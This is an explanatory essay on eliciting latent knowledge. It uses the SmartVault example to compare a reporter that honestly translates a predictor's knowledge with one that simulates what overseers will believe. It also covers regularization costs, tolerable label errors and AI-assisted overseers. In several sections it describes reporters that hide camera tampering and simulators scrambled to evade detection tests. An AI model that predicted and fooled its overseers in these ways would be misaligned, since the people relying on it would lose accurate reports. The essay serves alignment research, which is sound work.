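# Making an overseer costly to simulate: strengthened, unpredictable and pooled overseers in training models to report what they know

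## What a model learns when an overseer marks its answers

Developers train many AI systems by having an overseer mark each system's answers, then using a learning algorithm to adjust the system so that its later answers earn better marks. The overseer may be a person, another model, or a person working with models. This training works as long as the overseer can tell a good answer from a bad one. It can go wrong once the system has information that the overseer lacks, because the system can then earn good marks in two ways. It can report what its information implies, or it can predict what the overseer will believe and output that. The two ways give the same answer on every question that the overseer judges correctly.

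The usual statement of this problem comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), the first technical report of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which researches how to make powerful AI systems do what their developers intend. Latent knowledge here means information that a model uses internally but that does not appear in its ordinary outputs. When it announced the report, ARC described the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

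### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues base their argument on an imaginary security system called the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and mechanical devices that protects a diamond. The devices combine in ways too complicated for the owner to follow, so the owner trains an AI to run them. The AI's central part is a predictor, a model that takes in the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the SmartVault carries out those actions. People judge from the forecast footage whether the outcome is good. A second model learns to imitate their judgments, and a search procedure then looks for the actions whose forecast that model rates highest.

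This arrangement rewards footage in which the diamond appears safe, whether or not it is. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake or interferes with the camera can score as well as one that protects it. More cameras would help for a while. Christiano and colleagues think independent sensors are worth having but don't rely on them, because a capable enough system might defeat any given set, and because an owner who has to keep buying sensors to protect the diamond from the security system is already in a bad position.

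Suppose a plan tampers with the camera, and the predictor correctly forecasts footage of an untouched diamond. The computation behind the forecast must have taken the tampering into account, or the forecast would have been wrong. The predictor "knows" that the footage is false only in this sense. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) reviews experiments on language models that lend the idea some support. These models can often estimate whether their own answers are right, and researchers have found, without using any labels, directions in a network's internal activity that track truth. The experiments necessarily concern questions whose answers the researchers could check, which are the easy cases for an overseer.

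To get at the predictor's knowledge, Christiano and colleagues add a reporter, a second output branch of the same network that shares the predictor's computation and uses it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can reliably label the reporter's training data only in cases they understand. So the developers let a weak AI run the vault, because people can follow its plans and its attempts at tampering are crude enough to see. They train the reporter on those cases and hope that it still answers honestly when the plans become too clever for anyone to follow. Christiano calls this the naive training strategy in *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. His impression from years of conversations is that a large share of the optimists among machine-learning researchers expect some strategy to produce this kind of generalization.

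### Two reporters that earn the same marks

What the reporter might learn depends on how the predictor works inside, and for this Christiano and colleagues assume a simple picture, the Bayes net. A Bayes net is a graph. Each node stands for a variable ("Is the diamond in the room?", "What is the voltage on this wire?"), and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends directly on the first. Each node comes with the probabilities of its values given the values of its parents, the nodes whose arrows point to it, and together these fix the probability of every complete state of affairs:

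P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Inference means holding the observed variables at their observed values and computing how probable each value of the others has become. In a small net with the nodes "diamond in the room", "camera tampered with" and "diamond on the screen", seeing the diamond on the screen makes it more probable that the diamond is in the room, but the increase is smaller the more likely tampering was to begin with. In a large net, inference can take an enormous amount of computation.

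The test case contains two such nets. The predictor has a large one, which gradient descent (adjusting a network's parameters step by step to reduce its error) has shaped only for forecasting. The human labellers have another, with nodes for the things people talk about. Nobody claims that real networks are this tidy. Christiano and colleagues argue that a good training strategy should not fail just because a predictor's reasoning is this simple, and they think a messier predictor would, if anything, be harder to handle.

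The direct translator is the reporter the developers want. The predictor fixes the nodes for the earlier footage and the planned actions at their known values and infers the rest. The translator then applies one function per human concept to the inferred values. For example, the predictor might have a node for every point in space recording what occupies that point, while the human net has a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The function searches the points for the diamond and sets the human node to match, and the translator answers from that node.

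The overseer simulator takes much less from the predictor: only the earlier footage, the planned actions and the forecast footage, which is to say only what the overseer would see. It then does the overseer's inference on that evidence. Christiano gives a formula for an idealised version in *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*:

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

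Here q is the question, ω the observations, s a possible state of the world, and O(s) what an observer would see if the world were in state s. The reporter considers every state of the world that would produce ω, weighs those states as the human would, and gives the answer that fits the result. It ignores anything the predictor has worked out beyond ω. ARC calls this reporter the "human simulator"; the wider term allows for overseers that are partly or wholly machines.

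In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a lay account of the problem, a robber tapes a photograph of the diamond over the camera lens and takes the real one. The predictor uses the earlier footage and the plan to infer that a photograph covers the lens and that the diamond has left the building, so it forecasts footage of a diamond on its pedestal. When asked whether the diamond is still there, the direct translator reads the inferred position, which is outside the vault, and answers "No". The overseer simulator starts from the forecast footage. A person who saw a steady picture of the diamond, next to a list of actions they couldn't understand, would conclude that all was well, so the simulator answers "Yes".

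| What happens | What the overseer would conclude | Direct translator | Overseer simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on its pedestal, in plain view | It is there | Yes | Yes |
| A robber carries it off in front of the camera | It is gone | No | No |
| A robber covers the lens with a photograph and takes it | It is there | No | Yes |

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* highlights the first and last of these cases. The footage is identical in both, so the simulator has to give the same answer, while the translator can tell them apart. If the SmartVault's search procedure accepts a plan because the simulator answers "Yes", the owner is again rewarding plans that fool the camera.

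Training on the first two cases cannot prevent this. Training lowers the loss, which measures how far the reporter's answers depart from the labels, and on those cases both reporters' answers match the labels exactly. Christiano and colleagues conclude that it is "not obvious which one gradient descent would find."

Wrong labels make matters worse. Suppose the developers collect 10,000 labelled clips, and 20 of the labels are wrong because a covered lens misled the labeller. A direct translator with a good predictor answers those 20 correctly, but training counts these answers as errors, giving it an error rate of 0.2 per cent. The overseer simulator reproduces the mistakes and has an error rate of zero. Moving the reporter from translating towards simulating therefore lowers the loss. This holds only for mistakes that can be predicted from the evidence. If a tired labeller presses the wrong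 key at random, no reporter can predict it, and the error raises the loss equally for both. Christiano and colleagues mostly set labelling errors aside, because they see plausible ways to remove them from the training set and think the problem is hard enough without them.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turn both halves of this argument into theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. One theorem states that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent becomes what they call an "evaluation simulator". This follows largely from their definition of a robustly capable agent, which behaves optimally, by the training objective, under every change in its environment. If the objective has mistakes built into it, such an agent has to repeat them. Real networks are only roughly optimal, and one might end up with the translator's 0.2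 per cent if simulating the overseer took a great deal of extra machinery. The other theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. In that case, a training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents *may* produce the simulator. Friedl and colleagues assume throughout that the developers and the model share the same set of variables, so their results do not cover models whose concepts do not match human ones.

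When the labels cannot separate the two reporters, any solution has to rely on some other difference between them. The obvious candidate is how complex each reporter is to represent and how much computation it takes to run. Intuitions differ on which reporter this favours. There may be a simple way to turn the model's picture of the world into ordinary language, which would make honest answering the natural thing to learn. But a model that already predicts people as part of its main task can reuse that machinery to predict its labellers, whereas it may have to learn the translation from scratch.

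### Builder, breaker and the worst case

Christiano and colleagues test ideas in a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a world in which it might fail. The builder says which reporter the strategy ought to produce in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that it could produce instead. The builder may then object that the world is implausible, which can force the breaker to add details until it is clear whether the story is coherent. If it is, the builder needs a new strategy; otherwise, the breaker needs a new story. The SmartVault argument so far is one complete round, in which the builder proposes the naive training strategy and the breaker responds with the overseer simulator.

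In the next round the builder improves the labels. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the footage from their knowledge of what they did. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9, while an observer happens to check 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer now gets the answer wrong, and training penalises it. The breaker replies with a reporter that still reasons in human concepts but reasons better than the observer and checks for all hundred weaknesses. That reporter does as well in training as the direct translator, but it fails later, when the SmartVault finds an attack that depends on a fact about transistors that no human knows.

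In a counterexample, the model must understand the question, give an unambiguously wrong answer, and have the information to know better, but the scenario need not be probable. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* allows any counterexample, however improbable. Christiano's version of the rule, in *My research methodology*, is a little milder, since he discards stories that contradict something known about the world. One of his own stories failed this test because it involved an AI that simulated the physical world in complete low-level detail, which is impossible when the computer running the simulation is part of that world. A less extreme version of the story survived. He writes that the basic camera-hacking story seems "pretty likely eventually" but is "far from certain".

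When the breaker wins a round, we learn that a strategy can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice. Christiano and colleagues say that some of the simplest approaches seem likely to play a part in practical alignment work, even though none survives the game. They keep the stricter standard because they fear that a method that works on AI of roughly human ability could stop working soon afterwards, with little warning or time to find another. The standard also saves time, because thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is faster than finding out how it usually behaves. Christiano put the chance of finding a strategy that passes at 25 to 50 per cent.

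In early 2022 ARC opened the game to outsiders and received 197 proposals, of which 32 won prizes. ARC had a counterexample to each of the main families of proposals, including those that won, but for some of the winners the counterexample only worked with an additional pessimistic assumption about the world. Under this method, a strategy that fails only under several such assumptions is better than one that fails under the first.

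### Two proposals

One response to the overseer simulator is to strengthen the overseer, for instance with AI assistants that point out what a person would miss. A stronger overseer mislabels fewer cases. The larger hope is that it will also be harder to simulate. A simulator has to reproduce the overseer's reasoning, so each addition to that reasoning should increase the computation it needs, while the direct translator still reads off what the predictor has already inferred. Having operators label their own tampering is a modest first step in this direction. Its weakness, as the breaker replies, is that a reporter can copy a stronger overseer's conclusions if it has enough computation to do the inference.

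The alternative is to make the overseer hard to predict, which Christiano considers in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*. The "instrumental policy" is his name for answering in whatever way gets a low loss. If developers keep the model from learning much about people, or about the details of its own training, it may be unable to predict its labellers without heavy computation and may answer honestly instead. A developer might also draw the judge of each answer from a pool, so that the model cannot tell whose beliefs to predict. Christiano is uneasy about hiding information because it amounts to "security through obscurity", which depends on keeping a fixed set of facts from an increasingly capable system. He also points out that the labelled answers, which developers cannot withhold, carry enough information for a model to infer how the labellers see the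 world.

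## The cost of simulating an overseer against the cost of reporting what the model knows

Both proposals rely on training to prefer a cheap reporter to an expensive one. Developers can create that preference by adding a regularizer to the training objective, a term that penalises some property of the model other than its mistakes. Christiano and colleagues write the quantity that training minimises as

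loss + λ × penalty

where λ is a number that the developers choose to set how heavily the penalty counts. Training also leans towards some models without anyone intending it, because the network's architecture and the learning algorithm make some functions easier to reach than others. Either kind of preference helps the direct translator only if the overseer simulator costs more, and the word "cost" covers at least three different things.

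### Description length, computation and data

A reporter's description length is the amount of information needed to specify it, given that the predictor already exists. In a neural network, this depends roughly on how many parameters the reporter needs and how precisely training has to set them. Its computation is the work it does to answer one question. Its data requirement is the number of labelled examples that training needs to produce that reporter.

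The translator at first seems to have a shorter description than the simulator. The simulator has to contain the overseer's whole model of the world, with every relation between its concepts, plus a procedure for doing inference in it, while the translator needs only one function per concept. Christiano and colleagues consider widening this gap by training a reporter to answer only one kind of question, such as which locations contain diamonds. The translator then needs only a few functions, but the simulator hardly shrinks, because what a person concludes about a diamond depends on what they believe about cameras, robbers and much else.

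The data requirement matters mainly because a smaller training set contains fewer wrong labels. The reporter can get by with less data if it shares parameters with the predictor, but Christiano and colleagues warn against this because sharing also lets the reporter reuse the predictor's model of people. They also think that an honest reporter may need a lot of data in the hardest cases, where translation is complex compared with the predictor.

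A program with a shorter description can need more computation. *Musings on the Speed Prior*, a post from 2022, sets out arguments for and against a speed prior, which is a preference for models that compute little. In one of its examples, a box of bouncing spheres, the shortest program for predicting the spheres' motion checks every pair for a collision, which for 1,000 spheres means 499,500 pairs at each step. If the spheres in the training data mostly hit close neighbours, a program that checks only neighbours runs much faster, but it is longer and fails once the spheres mix. In the extreme case, a lookup table that stores the answer to every training question is very fast but very long, and it is useless on a new question.

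Nobody has established whether ordinary training favours reporters with shorter descriptions or reporters that compute less, or how strongly. Common techniques such as weight decay (which pulls parameters towards zero) and early stopping penalise something like description length, and Christiano and colleagues list them as penalties on complexity. Training usually doesn't penalise computation. Developers fix the size of the network in advance and every question passes through all of it, so the reporter's computation is limited, but it gains nothing by using less. *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* points out that researchers have their own incentives to add a penalty on computation.

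The evidence in *Musings on the Speed Prior* and its comments is indirect, because none of it compares a translator with a simulator. The post cites double descent, a pattern in which performance on new data worsens as a model grows, until the model is just large enough to fit its training data, and then improves. Choosing the smallest model that fits would therefore give the worst performance, which suggests that a strong preference for little computation would hurt performance. The post proposes penalising depth, the number of successive steps, since networks with very different ratios of width to depth perform about equally well. A reader objected in the comments that double-descent experiments vary a network's width, which barely changes its speed. The same reader thought that the most important preference was for functions that a randomly initialised network is already likely to compute,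 rather than for speed or simplicity.

### The break-even condition

A simple model shows how cost and labelling errors trade off. Suppose the overseer is confidently and predictably wrong on a share *e* of the training questions, and each such error adds a loss of *ℓ* to any reporter that answers correctly. Everywhere else the two reporters give the same answers. Write C_S for the simulator's cost and C_T for the translator's. The simulator copies the errors, so the penalty is all it pays:

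simulator: λ × C_S

translator: e × ℓ + λ × C_T

Training that finds the lowest total chooses the translator if

e × ℓ < λ × (C_S − C_T)

The left side is the training loss the translator incurs by answering correctly when the overseer is wrong. The right side is how much smaller the translator's regularization penalty is than that of a model that simulates the overseer.

As an invented example, let λ be 0.001, let each error add a loss of 1, and let the simulator cost 60 units and the translator 40. The right side is 0.001 × 20 = 0.02, so the translator wins as long as the overseer errs on fewer than 2 per cent of the questions. The SmartVault developers with 20 wrong labels in 10,000 would be well inside this limit, and would need a cost gap of just over 2 units. If the simulator instead costs 30, the right side becomes −0.01, and the simulator wins even with perfect labels because the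 left side can't fall below zero.

In that second case a larger λ only makes the simulator win by more. In the first case it helps, but only up to a point, because the translator has to beat every other reporter as well as the simulator. Consider one that always answers "Yes", costs 1 unit and is wrong a fifth of the time. If the overseer errs on 1 per cent of questions, the totals at different values of λ are as follows (again with invented numbers):

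| λ | Translator | Simulator | Always "Yes" | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.014 | 0.006 | 0.2001 | Simulator |
| 0.001 | 0.050 | 0.060 | 0.201 | Translator |
| 0.01 | 0.410 | 0.600 | 0.210 | Always "Yes" |

Training favours the translator only when λ is between 0.0005 and about 0.005. A developer who can't measure how much computation each strategy takes doesn't know where this range lies, or whether it exists. *Musings on the Speed Prior* also points out that many arguments for penalising computation show that a suitable penalty exists without showing how to find it.

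The post's main objection concerns how penalties on computation and description length combine. A strong enough penalty on computation produces the lookup table. To rule that out, developers have to penalise description length too, and the translator may do far worse on that measure. Suppose the translator saves 50 units of computation but takes 150 more units to describe. It then wins only if the penalty per unit of computation is more than three times the penalty per unit of description, but raising the computation penalty too far brings back the lookup table. The post therefore expresses doubt that a speed penalty would be enough by itself, though it tentatively concludes that moving in that direction would increase safety.

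### How the two costs grow

The resources the simulator needs depend on the overseer's model of the world. If the predictor gets larger while the overseer stays the same, the simulator has nothing new to represent. The translator's needs depend on the predictor's model, because it translates from that model.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the question of how many people are in a room. A predictor that represents solid objects would need only a short translation function. The function has to be longer to pick out a person from molecules, and longer still if the predictor represents atoms or physical fields. They don't find the example realistic, and the function can't keep growing indefinitely because the physical world has finite complexity. They expect the more worrying mismatches between the predictor's concepts and ours to be messier than a series of ever finer descriptions,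 and they think it already plausible that translating from existing networks would be complicated. Translation could also take a lot of computation, because if the predictor has 10¹³ nodes, answering almost any question could mean looking at a great many of them.

The resources the translator needs may still have a limit. If the predictor "knows" only the facts its own computation uses, then reading them off should take little more machinery than the predictor already has, plus an amount that depends on the human model. That would make honest reporting feasible, but it wouldn't make it take fewer resources than simulation, whose needs don't have to grow with the predictor. A penalty can therefore favour the translator for a small predictor and the simulator for a large one, with the same labels and the same λ.

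### An example in the Game of Life

To check that their argument still holds when stated precisely, Christiano and colleagues work it through for a universe that consists of John Conway's Game of Life. The game is a two-dimensional grid of cells, each alive or dead, that changes in steps. A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and every other cell is dead at the next step. The people in this universe observe only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block of cells.

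The predictor has learned the true rules. It holds a probability distribution over complete histories of the grid. After each observation, the predictor discards the histories inconsistent with it, rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one, and uses them to forecast what people will observe next.

The people think in terms of objects. Their model includes a type "A", which has size 4 and stays still, and a type "D", which has size 5 and drifts diagonally. When two objects collide they become "active", a catch-all category for regions that grow and shrink at random and have a 10 per cent chance of settling down at each step. Like the predictor, people do inference by discarding whatever conflicts with the observations, but they consider histories of objects. They ask questions such as where the D now at position (4, 10) will be four steps later, to which the answer is (5,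 11).

Each object corresponds to an exact pattern of cells, so the right translation is clear. When someone asks for the probability that a D is at a certain place and time, the translator looks up the cell pattern for D and adds up the probability of every history in which that pattern appears there at that time. The simulator takes each of the predictor's histories and works out what block counts people would have seen. It does human inference on those counts to find the probability people would give to a D being there, then averages the results over the histories.

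The translator has to store the whole cell pattern of each object and compare every cell of the pattern with the grid, so its description and its computation both grow in proportion to the number of cells. The simulator stores only the rules by which objects move, collide and decay. These grow more slowly than the number of cells, since a large spaceship and a small one can both "move diagonally". The simulator then checks whether histories of objects fit the observations. Christiano and colleagues assume that the observations become coarser as the objects become larger, which would make this computation also grow more slowly than the number of cells.

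Made-up formulas show how the simulator can need less computation than the translator on large objects. Suppose that for an object of *n* cells, the translator takes *n* units of computation and the simulator takes 1,000 + 10√*n*. At 100 cells, the translator takes 100 units and the simulator 1,100. At 10,000 cells, the translator takes 10,000 and the simulator 2,000. Christiano and colleagues claim only that this is possible, and their conclusion depends on the assumption about coarser observations. But the example shows that translation doesn't necessarily take less computation, even if it seems like "just looking up the answer".

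It also causes trouble for a cleverer penalty, which the developers could apply to reporters that work with many predictors. A translator works with only one predictor, or a few very similar ones, because it depends on what particular nodes mean. A simulator works with any predictor that represents the footage in the same way. The justification for the penalty is that a good translation reveals much of the predictor's structure, so the information used to specify the reporter would also help specify the predictor. The breaker replies with a simulator that memorises the predictor, checks that it is connected to the right one, and gives nonsense answers otherwise. Memorising the predictor should take a lot of information if the predictor itself takes a lot to describe. In the Game of Life, the predictor's core consists of three rules, however many cells they govern, so memorising them takes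 very little information.

### Reusing the predictor's inference

The translator has a better chance of beating the simulator on computation than on description length. To answer even one question, the simulator has to do inference in the overseer's entire model. The predictor has already done inference in its own model to produce the forecast, and the translator can start from the result. This reuse also saves description length, but at most the length of the overseer's model, which is fixed. It can save as much computation as the simulator would use for inference, and that amount can grow as computers get faster.

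This matters because the simulator can't do perfect inference. It does the best it can with the computation available, and with less computation it makes more mistakes. So the simulator also has a loss, which the break-even condition left out. If *m* is the simulator's average loss from imperfect inference, the translator wins when

e × ℓ + λ × C_T < m + λ × C_S

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that both reporters use 40 units of computation and that the simulator gets 3 per cent of the training questions wrong for lack of time. The translator scores better as long as the overseer errs on fewer than 3 per cent, even though it uses just as much computation. Difficult training questions can therefore have the same effect as a penalty on computation.

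How much reuse is worth depends on how the developers measure computation. *Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022* presents the claim that reusing the model's net should always win, then answers that this relies on penalising depth, the longest chain of operations in which each has to wait for the one before. Depth can be far smaller than the total number of operations. Combining 10¹³ nodes in pairs takes about 10¹³ operations, but only 44 rounds if the pairs are processed at the same time. The translator therefore needs a huge amount of computation if the developers count total operations, but little if they count depth. A lookup table is also shallow, as a reader of *Musings on the Speed Prior* noted, so a depth penalty would be small for memorising too.

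Christiano and colleagues raise a more basic objection. The simulator only needs to do well on the training questions, and inference in the human model may be easy for those. If people take only a few seconds to work out what happened from the footage, a simulator can do it too, and the computation it needs is a fixed amount that a large enough predictor will exceed. Exact inference can't be easy in general, because some problems are practically impossible to solve. But this only helps the developers if such problems appear in training and the translator does better on them.

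A question that is hard for the simulator doesn't help if the predictor doesn't know the answer either. Suppose an operator in the SmartVault writes a message, encrypts it with a 128-bit key and leaves the result in front of the camera. Recovering the message by trying every key could take 2¹²⁸ attempts, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, which is too many for the simulator or the predictor. The predictor doesn't need to recover it, because it can forecast an image of the encrypted text without decrypting it. When the operator asks what the message was, the translator therefore has no answer to report. Both reporters have to guess and get the same loss, so the question doesn't favour either of them.

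A useful question would have to lie between these extremes, taking the simulator a great deal of work to answer when the predictor has already done that work. There is some reason to expect such questions to exist, because it is often easier to run a model forward from causes to effects than to reason back from effects to causes. A predictor that follows a plan step by step may compute the theft as an intermediate step in its forecast. An observer who has only the forecast footage and a list of incomprehensible actions has to search among all the possible explanations for the footage. The developers also need a correct label for each of these questions, so someone has to know the answer some other way, as an operator knows about their own tampering.

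Even then, the translator competes with simulators that take shortcuts, and one that runs in much less time with a slightly longer description could have a lower overall penalty. Christiano and colleagues would settle for a reporter that is not fully honest. In their view, the hardest part would be done if the reporter with the lowest penalty used translation as one of its internal steps, even if it sometimes departed from the truth it had worked out. They thought it plausible, but less than 50 per cent likely, that improved penalties could force most bad reporters into this form.

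One such penalty counts the reporter's own computation plus all the computation the predictor used to produce the nodes that the reporter reads. Suppose the predictor works through a robbery in 100 steps. The robber takes the diamond at step 30, and at step 90 a fake screen in front of the camera rips, revealing the theft. The translator can stop at step 30 and report that the diamond is gone, but the simulator needs the later footage to tell whether a person would notice.

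But the predictor's state sometimes settles what people will believe before it settles what is true. Suppose the robber tampers perfectly with the camera at step 10 and plans to steal the diamond only if nobody will be able to tell. By then, the predictor's state already implies that people will think the diamond is safe. A reporter that stops as soon as it can show either that the diamond will be there or that people will believe so answers "Yes" after 10 steps, while an honest reporter needs 30. If this shortcut saves time on any of the training cases, the penalty favors it.

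Many entries to the Alignment Research Center's prize contest made the same cost assumption. Several entrants proposed to detect a simulator by testing how easily one could adapt it to predict human behaviour in general. A simulator with deliberately scrambled workings would evade this test, because no one could adapt it. Scrambling makes the simulator more complex and slower, but if it starts out much simpler and faster than the translator, it can remain so after scrambling. A detection test of this kind adds a fixed amount to C_S, which is enough only if the gap between the simulator and the translator was small to begin with.

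### Tolerable error rates

The break-even condition implies that if the translator has any cost advantage, training can still favour it despite some errors in the labels. Christiano and colleagues likewise argue that a strategy that favours the honest reporter when the data are perfect will also favour it when the data are very slightly imperfect. They can't say how large this margin of error is, because it depends on a strategy that nobody has found yet.

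They reason that if 10,000 examples are enough to train the honest reporter, any error rate well below 1 in 10,000 is tolerable, because the training set will then probably contain no errors. If errors are independent, the chance of a clean set is about 90 per cent at an error rate of 1 in 100,000, and about 37 per cent at 1 in 10,000. Producing a billion examples without a mistake would require an error rate of around 10⁻⁹, which they consider potentially achievable with "realistic levels of care and paranoia", though it would cost too much to be that careful about every example.

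More data can also make an advantage in description length matter less. One standard way to choose between models is to add the length of each model to the length of a list that corrects its errors, and pick the model with the smallest total. Suppose the translator is 1,000 bits shorter than the simulator and each correction takes 20 bits. The 1,000 bits then offset 50 errors, which is 0.5 per cent of a training set of 10,000 examples but 0.005 per cent of a set of one million. An advantage in computation doesn't shrink in this way if the developers penalise computation on every question.

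Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the errors that count. One is to stop training the reporter to match the overseer's exact answer. Instead, the developers generate an alternative to each answer and record a loss only if the overseer finds the original clearly worse. The simulator then gains no advantage from matching the overseer's arbitrary habits of phrasing. The method has trouble with answers that are matters of degree. If the diamond stayed in the room, the overseer cannot easily call a 10 per cent forecast clearly wrong from a single case, and the developers may need many samples to distinguish it from a 90 per cent forecast.

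Another suggestion is to train an AI to point out ways the overseer could be mistaken. An overseer who becomes unsure gives no label, so the model isn't penalised for answering that question honestly. This can happen often without harm, as long as enough questions remain on which the overseer is confident and right. A capable enough AI might be able to make a person doubt anything, so the method assumes that the AI raising the doubts is reasonably trustworthy.

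Developers could also look for the few training examples that push the reporter toward simulating the overseer. If they have some questions on which a translator and a simulator would disagree, they can estimate which examples most affected the reporter's answers to those questions, then discard those examples or relabel them more carefully. This works best when the translator already has the advantage and only a handful of bad labels favor the simulator.

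### What the remedies change

AI assistants are meant mainly to lower *e*. Giving the overseer a machine-learned model of the world serves the same purpose when the assistants can't explain enough. Pooling several overseers also lowers *e* if they don't all make the same mistakes.

Several of these remedies are also meant to raise C_S. Assistants do so by lengthening the reasoning that a simulator has to repeat, which should work better if C_S is measured in computation than in description length. There may be a limit to how much a person can understand, and so to how complicated a simulator has to be, whereas developers can keep giving the overseer more computation. They need relatively few high-quality labels to rule out a bad reporter, so they can use far more computation on each label than the model uses on an answer. Checking answers against one another is supposed to raise C_S by forcing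 the simulator to answer consistently across many questions. Drawing the overseer at random raises C_S if the simulator has to model everyone in the pool. It also makes some of the overseer's errors unpredictable, which removes them from *e*.

Penalties on computation set λ, and they help only while simulating the overseer takes more computation (C_S) than translating what the predictor knows (C_T). None of the changes to the overseer reduces C_T, which keeps growing with the predictor. The case for a stronger overseer therefore depends on C_S growing at least as fast, and it may not if a model can learn to guess the overseer's conclusions without reproducing its reasoning. Hiding information about people stops the reporter from borrowing the predictor's model of human behaviour, but Christiano and colleagues point out that the reporter could build its own, and that this could still be simpler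 than translating.

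## Overseers helped by AI

A trusted operator who tampers with the SmartVault and then labels the footage can get the labels right with much less work than an observer would need. The operator chooses each action for its effect, so they have confident and accurate beliefs about the few variables they worked with, while an observer has to find those variables among all the ones that might matter.

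In the example of the camera with a hundred weaknesses, an observer who checks three at random has a 3 per cent chance of finding the one the operator exploited. A reporter that copies the observer will therefore miss the tampering about 97 per cent of the time. To match the operator's labels, a reporter that reasons as people do would have to check all hundred, about 33 times the observer's work. If the operator combines three weaknesses, there are 161,700 combinations to check. Christiano and colleagues note that the space of possible considerations is generally exponentially large, so an operator can make the simulator's task far harder with little extra effort.

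Christiano and colleagues argue that the breaker's improved reporter, which does its inference in human concepts, doesn't need perfect inference to do as well as the direct translator. Suppose the operator exploits weakness number 9 and the predictor correctly forecasts normal footage. To make that forecast, the predictor must have inferred what the operator did, and a reporter that does enough inference in human concepts can infer it too. If the predictor missed the weakness, the direct translator has nothing to report and also gets the answer wrong. Either way, training gives the translator no advantage. The argument relies on the doubtful assumption that the reporter can find in human concepts whatever the predictor found in its own, using a similar amount of computation.

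The reporter still fails on the attack that depends on an unknown fact about transistors. An operator could only have carried out that attack by accident, and would have been as surprised by the result as anyone watching. A reporter that has learned to answer as the operator would may therefore report that nothing happened. Christiano and colleagues concede that a careful reasoner would not think an accident the most likely explanation for such an improbable sequence of actions. They still think a model could plausibly generalise this way, because training never contained anything so improbable. A better explanation might be, for instance, that someone has killed the operator and a more intelligent AI now chooses the actions.

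### Assistants that widen human understanding

Operators can only label tampering that they understand, so the next strategy uses AI to extend their understanding. People already revise their picture of the world by reading, arguing and running experiments, which Christiano and colleagues call "doing science". AI assistants could do this faster and on a larger scale. The assisted operator would then plan tampering that relies on the new knowledge and label the results. The reporter that training favoured in the previous round would mislabel these cases even with perfect inference in the original human model, so training would now penalise it.

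The obvious danger is that the assistants mislead the people they are supposed to help. There are several proposals for avoiding this:

- In *amplification*, a person splits a question into parts, AI assistants answer the parts, and the person combines the answers. Developers train a new model on the combined answers, and that model becomes the assistant for harder questions.
- In *debate*, two models argue for opposing answers and a person decides which argument is better.
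- *Recursive reward modeling* builds on the approach in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which first learns from a user's feedback what the user wants and then trains a system to achieve it. As *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the recursive version, models that have learned to predict human preferences give feedback to other models, so that each generation of reward models helps to train more powerful systems.

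Loosely, all three train assistants only on tasks that people can keep splitting until each piece is simple enough for a person to check. The same splitting could make an assisted overseer take a lot of computation to simulate. If a question splits into ten parts, and each part splits into ten more, through four levels of splitting, the overseer's judgment rests on 10,000 small answers and 1,111 steps that combine them. A simulator that followed the overseer's reasoning would have to go through all of them.

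Christiano and colleagues list many possible problems with these methods, then set them aside by assuming that the assistants do science as well as they can and describe the results honestly. Christiano had already spent some time on the obstacles to debate and amplification, and he thought the most severe difficulties were those that remain even under this assumption.

A difficulty remains because the predictor and the overseer acquire knowledge differently. Gradient descent shapes the predictor's model to forecast well, whether or not anyone can follow it, while the overseer's model improves only through changes that people understand. There is no particular reason to expect the two processes to yield the same knowledge from the same amount of computation. Christiano and colleagues compare a more powerful future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts how proteins fold, with a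 system that could also explain why a given protein folds as it does. The second could easily take far more computation to train.

The breaker therefore describes a reporter that does its best inference in the best model that people could understand *within the available computing budget*. Suppose training the SmartVault takes 100 units of computation, developers will use 10 more to make it safe, and passing all of its knowledge on to people would take 300. The overseer then understands much less than the predictor, and the reporter only has to match the overseer's understanding. As far as the overseer and the assistants can tell, the reporter answers every training question correctly. It then fails to report tampering that relies on knowledge they did not have enough computation to acquire.

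Christiano and colleagues claim only that this is plausible. A builder could defeat the counterexample by showing that people working with AI can learn anything gradient descent can, about as efficiently. They could not see how to show this, or how to show that the breaker was contradicting itself if it denied that people could learn some fact.

### Why the budget decides this round

ARC wants a method that uses only a little more computation than training the same model without it. Ideally, the extra computation would also grow more slowly than the computation needed to train the model. If the method used much more, a developer could get a more capable system for the same money by skipping it, and someone probably would.

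Under this requirement, developers can change the reporter more freely than the predictor. In an illustration from ARC's researchers, training the reporter adds perhaps 10 per cent to the cost of training the predictor. Doubling the reporter's training cost raises this to 20 per cent, which developers might accept. Changing the predictor is much riskier. If developers force it to use human concepts so that the overseer can follow its reasoning, they may rule out concepts that make its forecasts far more efficient, and a competitor without that limit would then get a better predictor.

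A developer who didn't care about losing ability could more simply train the model to predict what assisted people would forecast instead of what will happen. Debate or AI-assisted science could still improve those human forecasts. But the model's forecasts could be no better than those of the people it imitates, and the SmartVault was meant to run devices too complicated for people to follow.

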